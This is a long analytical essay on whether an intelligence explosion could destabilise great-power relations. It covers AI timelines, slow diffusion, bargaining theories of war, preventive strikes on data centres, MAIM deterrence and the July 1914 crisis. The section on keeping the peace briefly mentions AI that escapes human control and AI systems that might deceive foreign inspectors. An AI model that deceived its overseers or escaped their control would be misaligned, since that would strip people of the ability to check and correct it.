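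They changed their minds mainly because of METR's report. They calculate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold, and even their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. Several simpler extrapolations also support the new dates, mostly falling between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But several of these methods depend on figures from Anthropic, including its employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate sources. The model also badly underestimated the recent speedup, so its forecasts for the near future may be wrong in either direction.

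Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In a debate with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. They disagree mainly about whether AI could make roughly ten years of progress in six months by improving its own software, without more chips or real-world data. Erdil puts the chance of this at 10–20% over the next three years, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

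The host, Dwarkesh Patel, has moved towards Kokotajlo's view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He was impressed by how fast AI had advanced in areas where answers are easy to check, though this doesn't settle how much of AI research is like that. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still accepts that models are less productive because they are weak at learning on the job.

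An outsider could reasonably give substantial weight both to an intelligence explosion starting before 2030 and to it starting much later or never. Even Erdil, the sceptic in this debate, thinks there is roughly a one-in-five chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029.

### Why inventions spread slowly

Even if the invention half of the argument is right, Narayanan and Kapoor think in *AI as Normal Technology* that the effects on society would take decades. After someone invents a new method, companies have to build products with it, people have to decide to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work around them. Each step has its own speed limit, which faster invention does little to raise.

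Safety is one limit on how quickly AI reaches the world. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but a warning is of little use to the doctor by then. Mistakes like this make people test slowly. An AI can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing.

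Habits and unwritten knowledge also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

Their main historical example is the electric factory, which the economic historian Paul David studied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another twenty years to reach half. A steam-powered factory had one big engine turning long overhead shafts, with belts running down to the machines. At first, owners who switched to electricity often just replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts, which saved them little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine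 its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-story factories. Owners had little reason to do this while their old buildings were still profitable. Productivity in manufacturing took off only in the 1920s.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, applies a similar idea to the rise and fall of great powers in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding argues that this happened because the United States was better at spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. He attributes this to its training of large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. On this view, the country that first builds the best AI may gain less than the country that uses good AI most widely, and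 the balance between them would shift over decades, a much calmer transition than the one Aschenbrenner describes.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) now qualifies the normal-technology view. He thinks it is correct unless there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, though he doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. This condition matters because the other side predicts such a discontinuity.

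### What might move faster than electricity?

Electrification is a poor guide to AI in one respect. A factory owner had to buy motors and often a new building, while an office worker can use a new AI model on the computer already on their desk. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly reply that having a tool is different from using it well. But capable AI, unlike electric motors, could do some of the necessary reorganising itself, by rewriting old software, training staff or working out a better factory layout. So AI will probably spread faster than electricity did, at least in work done on computers. *AI as Normal Technology* said in April 2025 that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared to be modest, but METR's findings suggest that this is already out of date at Anthropic.

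Competition can also make people adopt technology faster, most obviously in war. Ukraine had few small attack drones when Russia launched its full invasion in 2022, and it made more than a million in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument gives no reason to worry less about conflict between states. But armies don't always adopt technology quickly. Ding and Allan Dafoe found in *Engines of Power* (2023) that electricity changed armed forces slowly and largely through its effects on industry.

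For volatility, the most important reply is that some shocks don't need wide adoption. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid destructive software called NotPetya in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread to companies around the world within about a day, even though the victims had not adopted anything new. The White House later put the damage at roughly $10 billion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's benefits and risks come when people deploy it, not when they develop it. NotPetya also did its damage when it was deployed, but a single deployment was enough.

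Diffusion that starts slowly could also speed up. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Still, a slow start is some evidence that diffusion will stay slow.

Slow diffusion protects some parts of society much better than others. Hospitals, courts and construction will probably take many years to change, whatever happens in AI laboratories. Hacking, surveillance and some weapons could change faster because they need the cooperation of far fewer people. Rapid change in a few such areas could make a period volatile even while most people's work and daily lives changed slowly.

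### What the economy shows in late 2026

If AI had already begun to transform production, workers should be producing noticeably more per hour, but economists have so far found only small effects. At 2% a year, output per hour takes about 35 years to double, and a new growth mode would have to be far faster than that.

The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, tries to isolate the effect of AI investment by running the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without it. He finds that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the accompanying stock market boom raises the figure to about 0.6%. These are effects of spending, which a country could also get by building things of no use. The calculation leaves out any gains from using AI, and Furman calls the signs of those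 "debatable and not large".

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They find that adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably comes from causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June, so it misses the second half of an eventful year.

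For now, these numbers support Narayanan and Kapoor on diffusion, but they are much weaker evidence against an explosion. An explosion that began inside AI research, as Aschenbrenner expects, would at first look much like this, with the pace of research doubled at one company and little effect on productivity elsewhere. A useful but normal technology would look much the same. Productivity figures will probably show which view is right only in hindsight, because they arrive months late and reflect what people have already put to use.

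Investment in AI is rising faster than productivity. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the American buildout will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country's canal, railway or electrification booms. The companies' spending is set to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026, so they increasingly rely on borrowing and on arrangements that make it harder to see who would bear a loss. If AI disappointed investors, it could cause a financial shock even without an intelligence explosion. According to Furman, the Fed's model implies that losing both the data-centre boom and the stock market gains would roughly reverse their effects, lowering GDP by about 0.6%. That would be fairly small compared with the recession of 2007–09, when American GDP fell by about 4%, though Furman stresses that the estimate comes from just one model.

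## Why might a fast shift in power lead to war?

The danger that most concerns Aschenbrenner is war between great powers. He thinks whoever leads in AI may soon be able to overpower everyone else, and rivals who agreed with him would anticipate this. Decades ago, political scientists developed a theory that explains why such a situation is dangerous, and why the speed of a change in power matters as well as its size.

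### Why don't states make a deal?

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that because war destroys lives and wealth, there should usually be a peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. The stronger state has a 70% chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. It can expect 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting, and the weaker state can expect 30 − 10 = 20. Any division that gives the stronger state between 60 and 80 leaves both better off than war would. Some leaders fight out of hatred, or because other people bear the costs. Fearon asked why sensible leaders who do care about the costs would ever fail to reach such a deal.

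One of his two main answers was private information. Each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and it has reasons to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought his country had about a 50% chance if it attacked at once. Those estimates add up to far more than 100%, so the two sides had little chance of agreeing on a settlement. Japan could hardly correct Russia's estimate by explaining its plans, because that would have helped the Russians prepare.

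AI could make this problem worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show what the models inside can do. A state could also enter a confrontation without knowing that enemy hackers were already inside its military networks. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that this kind of uncertainty is more destabilising than AI's actual abilities, and that a quicker race might therefore be safer.

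Fearon's other answer was the commitment problem, which can cause a war even if both sides have complete information. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, because no court or police force could make it keep the promise. The declining state may then prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. This is called a preventive war, and some historians think Germany's leaders reasoned this way in 1914. It differs from a pre-emptive war, in which a state strikes because it expects an attack very soon.

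Robert Powell, another political scientist, extended this argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). He showed that several seemingly different causes of war, including preventive motives and the advantage of striking first, share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. Bargaining fails when the shift is too big for the rising state to compensate its rival in the time available.

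### A worked example

Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 1 a year. Each year counts for 0.9 as much as the year before, so the prize's total value is

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10

One of the states is in decline. If it fights now, it has a 50% chance of winning, but from next year its chance will be only 10%. A war would cost it 0.5, and the winner would keep the whole prize for ever. Fighting now is therefore worth

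0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5

If the declining state waits, the most its rival can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year, the rival has to concede only enough to stop it from fighting, and by then fighting will be worth just 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 = 0.5. So waiting is worth at most

1 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.45

The declining state fights, although both sides would prefer a deal. If the rising state would also lose 0.5 by going to war, each side can expect 4.5 from fighting, while an equal split every year would give each 5. The rising state might sincerely promise that split. But a year later it could take 95% of the prize, and its rival would have no better option than to accept.

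Now suppose the same fall, from 50% to 10%, takes eight years, with the declining state's chance of winning dropping by 5 percentage points a year. At the start of the second year, fighting will still be worth 0.45 × 10 − 0.5 = 4. Waiting in the first year can now yield

1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6

This is slightly more than the 4.5 from fighting, so peace holds, and it holds by a growing margin in every later year. To keep the peace, the rising state has to concede 90% of the prize in the first year, 85% in the second and so on. It is willing to do this because it expects to take nearly everything later.

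The total loss of power is the same in both cases, and only the speed differs:

| Years the fall takes | Most the declining state can get by waiting | Does it fight? (Fighting is worth 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 | Yes |
| 2 | 3.25 | Yes |
| 4 | 4.15 | Yes |
| 6 | 4.45 | Yes |
| 7 | 4.54 | No |
| 8 | 4.60 | No |

The dividing line between six and seven years comes from invented numbers and has no real-world significance, but the general pattern doesn't depend on those numbers. When the decline is slow, the rising state can use each year's prize to compensate the declining state for the power it loses that year, but when the decline is fast, no single year's prize is big enough.

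### What the example leaves out

The example treats each state as a single person who knows exactly how power will change. It assumes that a war settles everything permanently, and that the rising state never concedes more than it has to. It also assumes that the declining state can't find allies, build new weapons or steal its rival's technology. Real states can do all three, which usually makes waiting more attractive.

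If the cost of war rose from 0.5 to more than 4, the declining state would accept even the one-year collapse rather than fight. A nuclear war would probably cost far more than that. But the example also assumes that a state that waits can lose no more than the prize. Leaders who expected a dominant rival to destroy their country would accept a much more destructive war to prevent it.

Leaders don't need to be convinced that superintelligence is near for the possibility to affect their decisions. Suppose the declining state isn't sure the one-year collapse is coming, and thinks that otherwise its chance of winning will stay at 50%. With the same losses from war as in the original example, it still fights if it puts the chance of the collapse above about 15%. The threshold is this low because the example assumes such small losses.

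The example also treats the shift in power as something that happens on its own, like population growth. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro point out that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments that states choose to make. If a rival can see the investment and would attack before it took effect, the state has good reason not to make it, and there is no war. The danger comes from investments that are easy to hide. A state may build a weapon secretly and reveal it only once it is finished, or a suspicious rival may attack a programme that doesn't exist. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the United States justified by citing weapons programmes that Iraq had abandoned.

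A country would find it hard to hide a very large AI data centre or the power lines that supply it, but could easily conceal that the models inside had started to speed up their own development. Private companies also make many of the decisions about AI for commercial reasons, so a government that wanted to reassure its rivals might first have to restrain its own industry.

### How large could the shift be?

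Aschenbrenner's main illustration is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had one of the world's largest armies, but an American-led coalition defeated it after weeks of bombing and a hundred hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. It used technology that Iraq could understand, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If AI could fit a decade of military research into a year, a two-year lead would be like having weapons twenty years ahead of an enemy's.

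But technology explains only part of the coalition's victory, since even American marines in tanks designed around 1960 suffered very few losses. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the military analyst Stephen Biddle argued that the victory was so one-sided because advanced weapons let the coalition exploit Iraqi mistakes. Iraqi units prepared their positions badly and often failed to post sentries who could warn them of an attack. A more competent army might have done much better with the same equipment.

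Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner recognises that this matters, but argues that superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage them, and automated factories might build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. If so, the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage over every other country, including the nuclear powers.

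Fearon's theory explains why such a shift would be so dangerous, but he doubts that AI would cause one. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that nuclear weapons made the old balance of power much less important. Before 1945, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear power can destroy the cities without defeating the army first. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. The United States has overwhelmingly more money, soldiers and warheads than North Korea, but this has not stopped North Korea from building more warheads.

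Fearon compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, in which size and skill determine the winner. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as its strength.

To escape this, a country would have to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one from reaching its target. A disarming strike would need to find every submarine, mobile launcher and bomber at nearly the same moment, using thousands of pieces of equipment that nobody had tested together in a real war. If the strike took a thousand independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, the chance that they all worked would be about 37%. AI could make each step more reliable, but Fearon doesn't see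 how it could give a leader a trustworthy estimate of the overall odds.

The defender would also have time to respond. It could build decoys, keep its submarines in large lakes, or hide warheads on the seabed or even inside the enemy's country. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would travel under American missile defences, apparently in part because it worries about those defences. A general could choose the direction of an attack by flipping a coin, and the enemy could not predict the result, however intelligent it was. A country with an idea for a new weapon also has to fund it, build it and train people to use it, which gives rivals more time.

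Fearon still sees some danger. AI might help a country seize less vital territory, and it could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. If leaders feared for their deterrent, they might build more weapons and adopt riskier ways of controlling them. He also has no answer to an AI that could brainwash an enemy's leaders or generals, though he thinks this would cause even bigger problems than the loss of a deterrent. He worries more that AI will help small groups make biological and chemical weapons.

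Fearon doubts the value of trying to define superintelligence when people can't yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine, as viruses once were, without being improbable. Their point is fair, but it doesn't show that a disarming strike is likely, and Fearon gives specific reasons why it would be difficult. His argument is strong for the next several years, but weaker for a world in which AI has transformed manufacturing as well as research. It is also little comfort to most countries, which have no nuclear weapons of their own.

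Espionage could also reduce the shift. A trained AI model is a set of files, so a spy who copied them could wipe out a lead that had cost hundreds of billions of dollars to build, though the thief would still need enough chips to run many copies. Aschenbrenner complained that American AI companies protected their secrets very badly. If he was right, the United States might lose the lead he wants before it could use it. In his chapter of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans get to AGI first, copy what they did and then try to use it better. A country with this strategy would gain little by destroying the laboratories it was copying from.

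### Would anyone attack a rival's AI programme?

A state could be wrong about how far AI will shift power and still start a war to prevent it. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from RAND, ask when leaders might do so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes their list of key variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025):

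- what kind of shift in power leaders expect
- how well a preventive attack would work
- how much it would cost
- whether leaders think a conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

The worked example includes the first three in some form but leaves out the last, which may matter a great deal. Britain doesn't consider bombing American data centres, even though it may fall far behind the United States in AI, because it doesn't expect the United States to attack it.

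Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. Although a state without AGI has more to fear, a state that already had it would know what AGI could do, while other governments would be guessing. It might also have better means of attack, such as AI hackers, and less fear of retaliation. The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 is a natural test of this idea.

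A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, restates the finding in terms of preventive attacks, a broader category than preventive war. In the RAND collection, Mueller lists missile strikes, hacking, sabotage, assassination and coercive threats among the possible methods, and chip factories, power stations, investors and researchers among the targets. Some of these attacks would be cheap and hard to trace. He points out that a low chance of success does little to deter an attacker who risks almost nothing by trying. So even if war is unlikely, sabotage could be fairly common, and one side might respond to it more violently than the other expected.

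Leaders' beliefs affect the risk of war as much as the technology does. Clark quotes the study's finding that the odds of an attack are highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. The odds are lower if leaders expect AI to spread slowly, because a country that falls behind would have time to catch up. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers, because leaders who don't understand powerful AI may fail to prepare for it, but convincing them of its importance may lead them to attack.

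Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a great power would attack a rival over AI. Policymakers have tended to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, it isn't clear that cyberattacks would do enough damage, and the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either of them starting a war over what looks like harmless research. But the United States did risk nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the risk, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory.

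The idea has already entered the policy debate. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports on a proposal by Jacob Stokes, who advised the Obama administration on national security. Stokes is not recommending an attack now, but he wants the US government to plan for extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres, in case a surprise breakthrough puts China close to AGI. According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps*, on the French site Developpez.com, he warns that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. Contingency plans are routine, but Chinese leaders who read about these could reasonably decide to hide their most advanced work, which would make it harder for the United States to tell when China was not close to AGI.

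In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. This is weak evidence about what one nuclear power would do to another, but it shows that a government at war may attack commercial data centres.

### Does racing ahead reduce the danger?

Aschenbrenner thinks the United States should try to build a healthy lead. It could then give up some of that lead to work on making AI safe, and could negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he seems to assume China would let this happen without starting a preventive war, and would then either accept American terms or be easy to disarm. The commitment problem makes this a serious objection. China would have to trust the United States to keep its promises after becoming far stronger, and if the American effort were public,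 Chinese leaders would know they had little time to act.

War is one of the three risks in their title. The United States might also lose the race, or the winner might lose control of the AI, because competitors desperate to finish first have less time for safety research. They think China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could provoke one. They may be wrong about China, since outsiders can't know what a secretive government is doing in private. Still, the United States should want good evidence that a race exists before joining one, because joining could create the threat it fears.

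The argument for racing is stronger if a rival would build dangerous AI whatever the United States did, because American restraint might then only change who gained the advantage. So the disagreement depends largely on whether restraint by one side would lead to restraint by the other, and on whether either side could verify the other's restraint.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some people think the threat of sabotage could itself keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. They argue that if one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, perhaps starting with covert interference with a model's training and going as far as bombing data centres. Expecting this response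 would deter states from trying.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy institute IAPS, breaks the argument into three claims about a US project to build superintelligence. The claims are that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, that China would therefore act to stop the project, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a third world war. If each claim had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be a 34% chance that all three were true. The first claim requires a large gap between the two countries, so China might tolerate American superintelligence if its own systems were only slightly behind.

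Under Debs and Monteiro's theory, MAIM would work if each side could see the other's progress and stop it in time. Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts both conditions. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He adds that intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia and could easily mistake an ordinary advance for the decisive one.

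Mazarr also thinks the analogy with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could win by striking first, whereas MAIM would require both sides to stay permanently ready to strike first. This comparison damages the case for MAIM, at least in its more violent forms. MAIM is more plausible when it relies on covert sabotage, which a state could use repeatedly to delay a rival without starting a war. But sabotage might not delay a well-protected project for long, and a rival that couldn't tell whether a failed training run was an accident or an attack might retaliate by mistake.

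Mazarr suggests an alternative he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would keep up in AI, gather better intelligence about the other, and protect its society and infrastructure so well that a surprise attack would achieve little. He admits there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. He also expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, without giving anyone an absolute advantage. If a single country made a sudden leap, promises and better defences might not be enough to calm its rivals.

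RAND has since published a similar plan, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). It recommends that the United States prepare to survive the transition whatever course it takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to quickly counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons. In the worked example, these measures would make a preventive attack less likely to succeed and falling behind less disastrous. The second effect may matter more, since a state that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has much less reason to fight before it happens.

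Resilience also has drawbacks. Mueller notes that a country has to pay for most defences in advance, that they may slow its AI research, and that an attacker can choose whichever weak points remain. Well-protected data centres would also reduce the pressure for restraint that MAIM relies on, since each side might feel safer racing ahead if neither could stop the other's project. I expect resilience to be worth these drawbacks where the alternative is two nuclear powers waiting for a reason to bomb each other, but it makes some agreement on the pace of AI more important.

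### What could keep the peace?

AI could also give states less to fight about. Rendall and colleagues note that explosive growth might largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict. But in the bargaining model, growth alone doesn't make war less likely. If the prize became ten times as large from next year, the declining state would have even more reason to fight for it now. Abundance helps if people care less about each additional gain. A tenth of the larger prize would be as large as all of today's, which might satisfy a government that mainly wanted its people to live well, but might not satisfy one that wanted status, security or control of Taiwan.

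Growth also discourages war if fighting would destroy that growth. An attack that wrecked chip factories and data centres could deprive the winner of many years of extraordinary growth, a much greater loss than the same attack would have caused a few decades ago.

Better verification would reduce the problem of private information. In the RAND collection, Miles Brundage suggests tracking computing power. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, and few companies can make the best ones, so inspectors might be able to find out where most of the chips are and what they are used for. The aim would be to reduce unexplained computing power to an acceptable level. This would work best for the largest AI projects, which are also the most likely to cause a sudden shift in power. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are less hopeful in the same collection. They argue that civilian and military AI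 often look identical, so inspectors might have to see so many military and commercial secrets that governments would refuse to let them in.

Commitments are harder to improve than information, because the rising state has to keep its promise even after it becomes powerful enough to break it. AI might eventually help if a country could build its most powerful systems to refuse to attack others, and let foreign experts examine them. The experts would need to be sure that the systems couldn't deceive them and that the government wasn't hiding others, which nobody can currently guarantee. Two countries could also develop the most advanced AI jointly, so that neither had to rely on the other's promises about how to use it, but they would need to trust each other enough to start.

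The worked example leaves out one reason for states to cooperate, which is that they could all lose. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds in a game-theory model that shared dangers, such as AI that escapes human control, could create conditions for cooperation. Rendall and colleagues likewise argue that no country benefits if a rival loses control of its AI, so each has reason to share its safety research. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing AI safety research would not remove the fear of a stronger rival, but governments could start without first agreeing on who should lead.

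Most of these remedies take time. Brundage notes that past arms control agreements needed years of research and negotiation. AI may speed up the research, but the AI systems best able to verify a treaty may appear only after the shift in power has already begun. By then the leading state would have less reason to accept limits, and its rivals could not wait as long for an agreement.

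## What do the two world wars suggest?

The years from 1914 to 1945 are the best historical support for the idea that new technology and shifting power together produce catastrophe. Armies fought with machine guns, poison gas, tanks and bombers, the balance of power in Europe shifted several times, and two world wars killed tens of millions of people. But these years are much weaker evidence about the chance of war in an intelligence explosion if technology only made the wars deadlier and didn't help to cause them.

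### July 1914 by date

On 28 June 1914 in Sarajevo, Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. In 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*, the historian Annika Mombauer traces what followed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 July | Germany promises Austria-Hungary full support, even if a European war results |
| 7 July | Austro-Hungarian ministers agree to provoke a war with an ultimatum Serbia can't accept |
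| 23 July | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia 48 hours to reply |
| 25 July | Serbia accepts most of the demands, Austria-Hungary breaks off relations, and Russia begins secret military preparations |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | Russia orders mobilisation against Austria-Hungary |
| 30 July | Russia orders full mobilisation, which includes its border with Germany |
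| 1 August | Germany mobilises and declares war on Russia |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France |
| 4 August | Germany invades Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany |

Little happened in public for 25 days after the murder, and then five great powers went to war in less than two weeks. Austria-Hungary caused both the delay and the rush. Many of its soldiers were on leave to bring in the harvest, which had to feed the country for a year. Its ministers also wanted the French president, Raymond Poincaré, to finish a state visit to Russia first, so that the two allies couldn't plan a response face to face. They timed the ultimatum for his departure by sea, and he didn't reach France until 29 July. Serbia's prime minister was away campaigning, and according to Mental Floss' *WWI Centennial*, the finance minister had to receive the ultimatum in his place.

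The Austrians had told their envoy to break off relations whatever the Serbs replied. They chose the 48-hour deadline because they didn't want anyone to have time to find a peaceful solution, so it had little to do with the speed of modern technology. They had already spent more than three weeks on their own plans, longer than the Cuban missile crisis lasted. Extra time does much less good when leaders have decided they want a war, though the Kennedys may have been right that extra days helped them.

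The telegraph did speed up the last stage. Without it, news of the ultimatum would have taken two or three days to get from Belgrade to St Petersburg by train, and Serbia couldn't have consulted Russia before the deadline. *Under the Wire*, Nickles's history of the telegraph in diplomacy, argues that the faster pace of disputes invited more emotional decisions. On 29 and 30 July, the German Kaiser and the Russian Tsar sent each other telegrams that crossed on the way and confused both governments.

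CircleID's *Telegraph 1914 to Twitter 2014* (2014) goes further and blames the failure of diplomacy mainly on diplomats who couldn't cope with the speed and volume of telegrams. This is hard to believe, because the same governments had used the telegraph while settling crises in 1909, 1911 and 1913. Rendall and colleagues worry that AI could similarly flood leaders with data in a crisis, when they have little time to check it. The worry is reasonable, but in 1914 the flood of messages came after Vienna had decided to fight Serbia.

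Railways put more pressure on leaders than telegrams did. To mobilise, a country called up its reservists and sent them to the frontier by train, on timetables that staff officers had prepared long in advance. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, finds that governments detected most of each other's secret preparations within 6 to 18 hours and responded in a day or two. He estimates that a country could gain two to four days at most by moving first, but many leaders thought even that might decide the war.

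Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, announced a mobilisation against Austria-Hungary alone. His generals then told him they had no plan for this, and that improvising one would throw the railways into confusion if Russia later had to face Germany too. Russia ordered full mobilisation at 6 p.m. on 30 July. Berlin received reliable confirmation at 11.45 the next morning and ordered its own preliminary measures at 1 p.m.

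The German plan left no pause between mobilising and attacking, because German troops had to seize Liège, a Belgian railway junction, before the Belgians could prepare to defend it. The army kept the planned attack on Liège so secret that even the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, didn't know about it.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor called the result "war by timetable". Van Evera thinks Russia's rigid plans mattered less than people claim, since Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of Russia's partial mobilisation, before it knew of the full one. Generals in both countries also seem to have overstated how hard it would be to change their plans. The timetables took away the last few days in which someone might have stopped the war, but they don't explain why Vienna and Berlin had already been willing to risk war for weeks.

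Barbara Tuchman made the timetable story famous in *The Guns of August* (1962), which President Kennedy had read. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls her interpretation mistaken but says it was of considerable value during the Cuban missile crisis.

### Why did leaders accept the risk?

Van Evera's explanation is that Europeans thought attacking was much easier than it was. Railways, barbed wire, machine guns and rapid-fire rifles had strengthened the defender, as the American Civil War and the Russo-Japanese War had shown. Yet every European power adopted an offensive plan between 1892 and 1913. The French general Ferdinand Foch claimed to prove mathematically that better guns helped the attacker. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute, and if everyone fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000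 more. But the ratio is two to one in both cases, and the attackers have to cross open ground while the defenders shoot from trenches.

If attacking is easy, even a small lead matters a great deal. Each side wants to move first, and a country that expects to fall behind wants to fight soon. Van Evera argues that technology played a large part in the outbreak of war in 1914, but mainly because leaders misunderstood it. If they had understood the strength of defence, they could have let a rival start mobilising first without panicking. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), he later tested the wider theory on Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States, and concluded that war is more likely when conquest is easy.

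Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, disagrees. He argues that German leaders didn't misjudge modern war, didn't rely on a bold plan for quick victory, and weren't driven to attack by fear that their enemies would move first. If he is right, they knowingly risked a terrible war, and mistakes about technology explain much less about why it began.

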